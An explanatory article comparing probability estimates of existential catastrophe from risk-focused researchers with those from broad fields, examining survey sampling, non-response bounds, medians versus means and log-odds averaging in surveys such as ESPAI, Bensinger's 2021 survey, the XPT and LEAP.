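# Catastrophe estimates from existential-risk researchers compared with those from their wider fields

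## The two groups and the explanations for a gap

Governments, charities and researchers sometimes need a probability for a disaster that has never happened, such as a pandemic that wipes out humanity or a permanent loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the available estimates come from people who chose to work on such disasters, and scientists who took up machine learning or virology for other reasons often give different ones. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a median answer of 30%. In a survey of machine learning researchers in general that appeared in 2017,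 respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from machines that outdo human workers at every task at 5%, according to a database of estimates by Aird (2020). The difference between the two questions may explain part of the sixfold gap.

### Who belongs to each group

The risk-focused community consists of people who chose to work on existential or global catastrophic risk, at research institutes, at funders or in safety teams. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe a similar set of researchers in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). Their set includes the staff of bodies such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, plus anyone who consciously directs their research at these dangers. One of the funders is Open Philanthropy,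 to which Bensinger also sent his questions.

A broad field consists of everyone who does research in a discipline, whatever they think of its dangers. In practice, the machine learning field usually means the people who publish at its main conferences. Biology includes virologists and public health researchers, nuclear policy includes analysts of deterrence and arms control, and climate science includes the people who build and test climate models.

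Some people belong to both groups. An engineer on an AI company's safety team may publish at the same conferences as colleagues who never think about extinction, and Bensinger's survey went to staff at OpenAI and DeepMind as well as to the institutes. Anyone comparing the groups needs to state how they classified such people, because moving a few dozen from one group to the other can change the result.

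The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of living humans within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological results with its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports these definitions. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

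### What depends on the choice of number

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at FHI, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known book on these risks. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (roughly, AI that pursues goals at odds with human values) at 1 in 10 over a century. James Fodor, who published a critical review of the book, puts it at 0.05%, as Aird records. Suppose a programme would cut this risk by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. On Ord's number the programme saves 80 million lives in expectation; on Fodor's it saves 400,000. Either figure could justify a large budget, but a ministry dividing a fixed sum between AI safety and vaccines would divide it very differently. (Fodor considered only one route to disaster, and offered his number mainly to show how far he disagreed.)

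A higher estimate of extinction risk can justify spending less on the future, because a benefit counts for less today if people are less likely to be alive to enjoy it. When it set its discount rate, the British Treasury's 2006 review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century. Aird leaves this figure out of his database because the Treasury's economists did not mean it as a forecast, but it still affected how much weight they gave to future generations.

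The estimates are also relevant to career and donation decisions within the risk-focused community. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) points out that Ord rates "unforeseen" man-made risks about 33 times as high as nuclear war. Aird suggests that if this is roughly right, advisers might direct more people towards broad work such as improving institutional decision-making. He adds that the size of a risk is only one consideration, since some problems are easier to work on than others. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh has also used Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 in a speech, and a British prime minister quoted Ord's book at the United Nations.

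### What such a probability can mean

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions of a 1 in 6 chance of rain by counting how many of the days given that number were wet. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, uses this example to explain why extinction forecasts can't be checked the same way, since extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to record the result.

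Human history limits how high the risk from natural hazards can be. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower. Ord uses this argument, but it doesn't apply to technologies invented within living memory. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) observes in *Extinction of the human species* that, for unprecedented developments, researchers must often rely mainly on the subjective judgement of experts.

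A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a probability of 1 in 6 means that, given everything they know, it seems as likely as rolling a three with a fair die. To find such a number, a person can imagine a bag of red and white balls and vary the share of red balls until drawing a red one seems as likely as the event. That share is their probability. It reflects what they know, so two people can honestly give different probabilities for the same event.

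Some answers are still better than others. Beard and colleagues note that people who give subjective probabilities have to explain their reasons, which others can then criticize, and have to revise the number by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. In most sciences there is soon enough evidence that the starting belief stops mattering. There is little evidence about existential risk, so the starting belief keeps much of its influence, and two careful people who start with very different estimates may continue to disagree for decades.

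Ord says that he means his numbers to convey at least the order of magnitude of each risk. Stern suggests reading them as a ranking, in which Ord thinks AI more dangerous than climate change and climate change more dangerous than asteroids. That reading is too weak, because most Bayesians also hold that a degree of belief has a size, which fixes the odds at which a person would bet. Stern is more convincing when he says that nobody can check whether the sizes are right. Even when there is a historical record, people can disagree about the estimate. A calculation from craters on the Moon gives a chance of about 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century, while Ord's figure for extinction by asteroid is 1 in a million.

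### The early numbers

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. The survey asked for their best guess at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. Ord's table in *The Precipice* covers more hazards, but it gives only his own estimates, and they are for existential catastrophe over the hundred years to 2120.

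| Hazard | Sandberg and Bostrom: a billion dead by 2100 (median) | Sandberg and Bostrom: extinction by 2100 (median) | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 10% | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | not asked | not asked | 1 in 1,000 |
| All causes | not asked | 19% | 1 in 6 |

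The 2008 respondents' median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that they expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone. For nuclear war the median fell tenfold between the two levels, and for natural pandemics it fell a hundredfold. So no single factor converts catastrophe estimates into extinction estimates. The respondents also rated weapons from molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) as high as AI, at 5%. By 2020 Ord had put nanotechnology in a group of "other" man-made risks with a combined probability of 1 in 50.

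Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take their results "with a grain of salt". They left blank answers out of the medians, although some may have meant zero, and did not state how many people answered. The participants had also chosen to spend several days at a conference on global catastrophe.

Ord's 1 in 6 is his best guess at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, which includes an irrevocable collapse as well as extinction. He explained this in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), after Wiblin introduced his table of estimates as showing chances of human extinction. Ord counts the catastrophe as happening at the point of no return, even if the deaths come much later. The figure also assumes that people will wake up to the dangers and respond. If the world carried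 on mostly ignoring them, he would say 1 in 3. For AI, he multiplies two guesses: a 50% chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

Ord wrote in the caption to his table that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird found this surprisingly confident for the topic and thought that uncertainty of orders of magnitude might still be appropriate. He also could not tell which AI disasters Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers, because Ord never states whether deliberate misuse by a power-hungry owner counts as "unaligned". In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen, and the pandemic and AI risks had changed in no clear direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually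 to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much.

ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the two overall figures are similar. They cover slightly different time spans, which a standard conversion can correct. If a risk of *p* over *n* years is spread evenly, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(100/*n*), so 19% over 92 years becomes about 20% over a century, compared with Ord's 17%. But Ord's figure covers more outcomes than extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone would be lower. His estimate may also not be independent of the survey, since he worked at the institute that published it. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers or talked at length.

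### Why the groups might differ

One possible explanation is a selection effect, a difference that arises because people with certain beliefs are more likely to join a group, stay in it or answer its surveys. If some residents of a town formed a flood-defence committee, its members would probably give a higher chance of flooding than their neighbours, even before the first meeting, because worry led them to join. Williams describes a clear case in which the organisers of the XPT recruited some of their experts on biological risk through a forum for effective altruists (a movement in which existential risk is a major cause) and through organisations that work on existential risk. The organisers therefore expected these experts to be more worried than, say, people attending the Global Health Security Conference.

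An expertise effect arises when one group has studied the question longer or better. Expertise can raise an estimate, as when a mechanic knows what a knocking engine usually leads to and the driver doesn't, or lower it, as when pilots are calmer about turbulence than passengers. For catastrophic risk, it is unclear which group has the more relevant expertise. A machine learning researcher may know far more about how the systems work, while a member of the risk-focused community may have spent years studying how a failure could spread through the world.

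Private information consists of facts that one group has and the other cannot yet see. For example, a cook may know that the restaurant's fridge failed last night when the diners do not. The diners would need the cook to tell them, since no amount of training would reveal it. Staff at an AI company who test a model months before its release could similarly know things about it that outsiders do not.

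These explanations lead to different predictions. If expertise accounts for the gap, people from the broad field who study the question for as long should move towards the other group's view. If private information does, the gap should shrink once the facts come out. If selection alone does, recruits should have differed from their field before they joined, and study should change little. The explanation also matters to outsiders, who have good reason to defer to better knowledge but much less reason to defer to a group that gathered because its members already agreed. Such a group could still be right, since its members may have come together because they noticed a real danger before others did.

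Incentives and social pressure can bias either group's estimates upwards or downwards. Researchers have a reason to find a danger large if their salary depends on it, or small if their salary depends on a product. But a high estimate can also make a technology sound powerful, or help win a grant for research on defences against it. Bensinger acknowledged that some respondents may have leaned towards his view because they knew he put a high probability on AI risk. By contrast, Beard and colleagues say that the engineer Martin Hellman openly chose his evidence so as not to appear "alarmist" when he estimated the chance of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Stern thinks Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 has about the right psychological impact for public argument, because 1 in 100 is easy to ignore and 1 in 3 sounds like raving, but he offers no evidence that Ord picked it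 for that reason. Ord's own explanation is that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about the risks and call them only "serious" or "severe".

The broad field is also self-selected. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it, and a biologist who thinks experiments with dangerous viruses are reckless may move to another specialty. The people who remain will tend to be less worried. In climate science, selection may have the opposite effect if concern about warming draws students in. The broad field's estimate is therefore not a neutral baseline, and selection in both groups may contribute to a gap between them.

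### The order of work

An analyst comparing the two groups should first establish who received the questions and who replied. The next steps are to use the same summary figure for both groups and to match the questions on outcome, time span and any condition, such as an assumption that the technology arrives. The analyst can then measure the gap and ask how much of it selection, expertise, private information or incentives could explain. Starting with the explanation is risky because some gaps result only from how the answers were summarized. The mean answer to Bensinger's question was about 40% and the median was 30%, so comparing one group's mean with the other's median could produce a gap of about ten percentage points between two groups with identical views.

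## Who was asked and who replied

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which its organisers choose whom to invite. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. If the people who answer differ in their views from those who don't, the result has non-response bias. For example, a hotel that emails every guest a feedback form may hear mainly from guests who had a terrible stay, in which case its average score will be lower than if every guest had replied. An analyst therefore needs to know what the organisers told people in the invitation and who had a reason not to reply, as well as the number of invitations and replies.

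Four surveys about AI recruited people in very different ways. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Since June 2025 the organisers of the XPT have also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

| Survey | Who could take part | How they came to take part | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues with a working email address (18,459) | Individual email with a vague description and $50 | 2,778 (15%) |
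| Bensinger, 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk, mostly at six organisations (about 117) | Directly or through a colleague | 44 (about 38%) |
| XPT, 2022 | Anyone who heard about the tournament and applied | Organisers screened volunteers for expertise | 80 experts |
| LEAP, 2025 | Prominent experts on AI and its effects | Organisers sought out people whom policymakers would consult | 339 experts |

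### ESPAI's list of authors

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues built the 2023 list for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) by collecting about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 addresses failed, leaving 18,459. For the 2022 survey, they had written to a random half of the authors at just two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people (17%) replied.

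The list is a reasonable stand-in for the machine learning field because it includes people regardless of their opinions. It includes safety researchers who publish at these conferences but omits engineers who build AI systems and don't publish. Everyone on it counts equally, regardless of seniority or number of papers.

The team tested whether money would help by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered the money to everyone. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Payment attracts people with no special interest in the subject, and a vague description makes it harder for people to accept or refuse because of their opinions.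 Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, gave the same reason for the uninformative invitations to the first survey, in 2016. She wrote "we don't know" about the views of researchers who had not answered her question on the effects of advanced AI, who outnumbered those who had by nearly four to one.

Critics have called 15% a low response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says it is ordinary for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys in 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 recipients. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way got 4%. A low rate doesn't by itself make a result wrong. If 15% of a list reply for reasons unrelated to their opinions, their answers will represent the list's opinions more accurately than those of 60% who reply because they are angry.

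### Worst-case bounds

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The share among everyone invited also depends on how the 85% who didn't reply would have answered. It equals *rs* + (1 − *r*)*n*, where *r* is the response rate, *s* is the share among those who replied and *n* is the share among those who didn't.

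The share of non-responders who would have given 10% or more, *n*, is unknown. If none of them would have, the overall share is 0.15 × 0.38, or about 6%. If all of them would have, it is 0.06 + 0.85, or about 91%. The replies alone therefore show only that between 6% and 91% of the invited researchers held this view. The gap between these bounds is always 1 − *r*, here 85 percentage points, so inviting more people at the same response rate would reduce the random error but not the gap.

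The worst case is even less informative for a median. When fewer than half of those invited reply, the median for the whole list could be anything from 0 to 100%, because if the non-responders all gave the same answer, that answer would be the median. This applies to both ESPAI and Bensinger's survey, even though Bensinger's had a higher response rate.

### Evidence that narrows the bounds

The lower bound assumes that all of the roughly 15,700 people who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, but most of them never saw a question. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of these left without answering anything. If all 492 left because they thought the subject absurd and would have given less than 10%, the share giving 10% or more among everyone who opened the survey would be 32% instead of 38%. If all 492 would have given 10% or more, it would be 47%.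 This range is much narrower than the one that counts everyone who didn't reply. AI Impacts adds that people who left without answering could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Almost all the remaining doubt about nonresponse therefore concerns the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey and had only the email to judge it by.

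People already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, but this can't account for most of the respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers probably were keener to respond, and a few of them wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them joined out of worry and gave at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share giving such an answer from 38% to about 31% (27.7 out of 89.7).

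AI Impacts has another reply, based on respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole group. Someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to answer a survey because of it, so this is good evidence that the median did not result from worried researchers being more likely to reply. It is weaker evidence about missing sceptics, since a researcher who had thought little about extinction, recognised the survey and deleted the email because the idea seemed silly would be absent from this subgroup too. In 2024 AI Impacts offered a link where people who declined could explain why. Twelve out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them objected to what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down, but twelve people are too few to show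 how common that motive is.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders. People working in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia 84% as likely. These imbalances bias the results only if the groups hold different views, and most of the characteristics showed no statistically significant link with beliefs about advanced AI. But respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outdo humans at every task about 11 years sooner than the others did, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. If that holds for people in Asia generally, their lower response rate lowered the survey's risk estimates.

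Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but there were too few of them on the list to change the result much. Suppose women were 8% of responders and 12% of non-responders, and so 11.4% of the whole list, and the share of women giving at least a 10% chance was 20 percentage points below the men's. Correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall share by less than one point. The shortage of industry researchers and highly cited authors is a bigger problem for readers who think these people know the most. AI Impacts reports that the industry respondents' median was also at least 5%, though that describes only those who replied. Comparing demographics cannot show whether worried researchers were more likely to open the email than otherwise similar colleagues.

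### Recognition and funding

The invitation was vague about the topic, but it included some of the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have discovered that the questions would cover extinction. In 2022 Grace sent out versions with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts, and one version with no logos. AI Impacts says that the response rate was 8–9% with each combination before further reminders, but concedes that this was not a careful experiment, since the batches were tiny and other parts of the invitation also changed. Even equal response rates would not show that the logos had no effect on who replied, because a MIRI logo could attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics. The 2016 survey is more reassuring, because it found the same median for extremely bad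 outcomes when AI Impacts was almost unknown.

Others object to ESPAI's funding, which came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Open Philanthropy, a funder within the risk-focused community. AI Impacts replies in the *FAQ* that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder. It adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then create some because it felt obliged to the funder. Outsiders can't check this argument about motives, but they can check that the team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance, published the full questions and the anonymised answers, and has kept nearly all the wording the same since 2016. These steps leave little room for adjusting the results afterwards, though they don't rule out a slanted choice of questions.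 Open Philanthropy also helped to fund LEAP, so anyone who rejects ESPAI on these grounds alone should reject LEAP as well.

### Bensinger's colleagues and contacts

Bensinger set out to survey the risk-focused community, so his sample should be judged by how well the 44 people who replied represent that community. He sent the questions directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives of OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley passed the questions on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics.

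The figure of 117 recipients is partly guesswork. As *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* explains, the Berkeley representative gave a number from memory, and FHI's count included perhaps five to eight people who may not have qualified. At OpenAI, a colleague posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel, asked only those who fitted the description to reply, and estimated how many people fitted it. The response rate would be 44% if the true total were 100, and 31% if it were 140.

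Some organisations may be missing altogether. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, although 17 of the 44 gave no identifiable affiliation. MIRI researchers, who tend to be among the most pessimistic, made up 15% of recipients and 19% of respondents who named an affiliation, too small a difference to matter much. Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. He also noticed that respondents with high estimates left far more substantive comments. If they were also more likely to reply at all, the result is too high, but the comments are only weak evidence of this. Lack of time seems unlikely to explain the missing replies, since people who received the survey in mid-May responded about as often as those who received it at the start of the month.

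### What "domain expert" means in the XPT

The XPT's organisers had no list of the people in each field to recruit from. They used the existential-risk channels that Williams describes, contacted university departments and research laboratories, and advertised through blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Analysts screened them by publication record and work history and chose 80: 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. Nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements, so there is no response rate from which to calculate bounds like those for ESPAI.

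Applicants also knew that the tournament was about existential risk. A call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, sought people who had "studied existential risk topics, formally or informally", and the application form included questions about their views on the subject. Participants had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, in return for $2,000 to $10,000. With a minimum of 36 hours of work, compared with 16 minutes for ESPAI, a busy virologist with no interest in human extinction would have had little reason to sign up.

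According to the tournament report, as quoted in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their record of accurate short-term predictions. Of the experts, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year, or about four hours a week, working directly on causes related to existential risk.

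In the XPT, a "domain expert" is someone with relevant knowledge of a risk. The term does not mean that the organisers sampled the whole field, so the experts' average estimate may not represent their field's. The expert group mixes people from the existential-risk community with people from the broader fields, so the gap between its estimates and the superforecasters' does not measure the gap between that community and those fields. A fairer comparison would at least separate the experts who already worked on existential risk from those who didn't.

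One reader argued in the same comments that the commitment selected for unusual experts. Superforecasters already enjoy forecasting tournaments, the reader reasoned, but an expert who agrees to spend months arguing about the end of the world is probably more open than most colleagues to strange ideas, including arguments for high risk. The reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This explanation is plausible, but the reader had no personality data to test it. Workload may explain much of the drop-out, since one participant described spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and losing motivation. According to the tournament report, those who signed up do not represent the experts in each field.

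### LEAP's chosen panel

For LEAP, the institute targeted the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel is therefore useful to a minister who wants to know what such advisers think. It is a weaker guide to the views of the whole field, because ordinary researchers are largely absent and a researcher can become prominent by holding striking views.

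The panel consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Forty-one of the computer scientists are professors, most of them at top-20 institutions, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy members come from organisations as varied as Brookings, RAND, the AI Now Institute and GovAI, which began as part of the Future of Humanity Institute. A median for the whole panel therefore combines answers from several broad fields and some of the risk-focused community, in proportions that the organisers set.

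Panel members answer a new survey each month, and the first three took a median of 44 minutes each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. An analyst comparing surveys has to check who is still answering, because the median could change when people leave the panel, even if no one changes their mind.

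The mixture of professions may not have affected the early results much. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the four expert groups in pairs on each suitable question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. But those questions were about how fast AI would advance and spread, and computer scientists and policy researchers could agree about that and still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

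## Medians, means and the minority who give high estimates

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer (the middle one when all are put in order) was 5%, and the mean (their sum divided by the number of respondents) was 16.2%. Reports of the survey can accurately cite either figure.

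### Ten invented answers

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities, in per cent: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30, 90. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 154, so the mean is 15.4%, and the two highest answers account for 120 of the 154. Without the 90% answer, the mean falls to 7.1% and the median stays at 5%. If the four highest answers were all 99%, the mean would be 41% and the median would still be 5%.

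The mean is higher than the median because answers can be further above the median than below it. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above. Estimates of dates can show the same pattern. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) asked experts for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of matching humans at most jobs. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, since respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012.

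### The 2023 answers

Nearly all ESPAI respondents also answered a broader question. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later in the survey, each person received one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. The table combines the medians and means in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) with the shares that Grace and colleagues published.

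| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

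The "5%" and the "16%" are the median and mean in the second row. Half of those 1,321 people gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must have given at least 27% on average.

On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and Grace and colleagues report that one in ten gave at least 25%. About 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. This group was about a third of the whole sample and more than half of everyone who gave 5% or more.

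Far fewer people think that disaster is as likely as not. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) found that 9% of respondents to the 2022 survey gave at least 50% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 3% in 2016. In 2023 the share can't have been more than about 10%, because only one in ten gave 25% or more. The upper limit is higher for the direct question in the second row, where at most a quarter of respondents gave 50% or more. The middle half of those answers spanned 19 points and included the median of 5%, so it can't have extended above 24%. Readers can count the exact share in the anonymised answers.

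Grace's chart of the 2022 answers shows the median, the mean and the minority who gave high estimates. Each respondent is a thin column divided into five bands, one for each outcome, and the columns are sorted by the probability given to the worst outcome. The height of the worst-outcome band in the middle column is the median, 5%. That band's share of the chart's total area is the mean, 14%. The people who gave the worst outcome 50% or more form what Grace calls the "big black bar of doom" at one end, and the bar's width is their share of the sample. The band for "on balance bad" outcomes covers another 17% of the area, so respondents on average gave a 31% probability to AI making the world markedly worse.

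### Round numbers

People asked a question like this tend to answer 5% or 10%, and few choose 4% or 7%. AI Impacts notes that the answers at the 45th and 47.5th percentiles were also 5%. On the long-run question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave between 5% and just under 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. If nearly everyone in the middle group wrote exactly 5%, the median would stay there until 8 in every 100 respondents dropped below 5%, or until 12 in every 100 moved up to 10%, which would raise the median straight to 10%.

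A median can stay the same while opinions change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean on the long-run question fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% both times.

The median can also change a lot when opinion has hardly changed. In the table, the median for the question about human inability to control AI is twice the median for AI advances in general, but the mean is only a fifth higher. The median doubles because the share giving at least 10% is just under half (47%) for AI advances in general and just over half (51%) for inability to control AI.

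Clustering also makes small differences in wording important. In the invented set, four people gave at least 10%, but only two gave more than 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the table's last three rows as people who gave "greater than" 10%, but their charts correctly label the same shares as 10% or higher. The share above 10% would probably be much smaller.

### Averaging in log-odds

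The ordinary mean is a poor way to combine very small probabilities. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, their mean is about 5%. If the second forecaster says one in a million instead, the mean is still about 5%, even though that estimate is a thousand times lower.

Averaging in log-odds preserves such differences. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The analyst converts each answer to log-odds, takes the mean, *L*, and converts it back with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)). For answers of 10% and 0.1%, the log-odds are −2.20 and −6.91. Their mean is −4.55, which converts back to 1.0%. If the second answer is one in a million instead of 0.1%, the result is 0.03%.

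Another advantage of this method is that if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. It therefore makes no difference whether the forecasters update before or after the analyst combines their answers. The ordinary mean of probabilities lacks this property.

Log-odds also reduce the influence of a moderately high answer. Without the zero, the other nine invented answers have an ordinary mean of 17.1% and a log-odds average of 8.0%. But answers close to certainty have more influence on the log-odds average than on the ordinary mean. If the person who said 90% had said 99.9%, the ordinary mean would rise by about one percentage point, while the log-odds average would rise from 8.0% to 12.8%.

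Zero breaks the method, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One person who answers 0% would drag the pooled probability to zero, whatever the other nine said. The analyst has to drop the zero or replace it with a small number, and the result depends heavily on which:

| Treatment of the one zero | Log-odds average of the invented answers |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 8.0% |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 5.3% |
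| Replace it with one in a million | 2.7% |
| Replace it with one in a billion | 1.4% |

Dropping zeros biases the result upwards because it removes the most sceptical people. Müller and Bostrom had a similar problem with respondents who ticked "never" instead of choosing a year, and left them out of the averages.

In the 2022 ESPAI, about a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a per cent, and points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It would make a large difference to a log-odds average. If a quarter of the answers are zeros, replacing them with one in a million instead of one in a thousand cuts the pooled odds by a factor of more than five. Anyone who publishes such an average should therefore show it with several replacement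 values.

### Common misreadings

In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and some gave far more. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. AI Impacts described this accurately when it announced the results, writing that "a third to a half of participants" gave 10% or more. The shorthand "half of researchers think there is a 10% chance" is close to the truth for some questions, but it omits "at least". "Participants" is also safer than "researchers", since most of those invited did not reply.

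A median estimate of 5% means that the researcher in the middle gave disaster a 5% chance. AI Impacts warned in 2023 against misreading it as "only 5% of researchers are worried". The share who are worried depends on what counts as worry. It is 58% if giving at least a 5% chance is enough, and 38% if the threshold is 10%. The share is closest to 5% if "worried" means thinking disaster at least as likely as not, which 9% did in 2022.

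Journalists have made smaller mistakes. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, but that was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high. A Washington Examiner headline, *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), attributes the median to researchers as a group, though the article correctly attributes this view to a majority. About 42% of respondents gave less than 5% on the long-run question.

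### Which figure to use

The median is the best single figure for the typical view in a field, provided the range of the middle half of estimates appears beside it, because a reader who sees only "5%" could assume that the field roughly agrees. To show the size of a worried minority, the analyst should give the share of people at or above a stated threshold, preferably more than one, because the share changes so much depending on whether the threshold is 5%, 10% or 50%.

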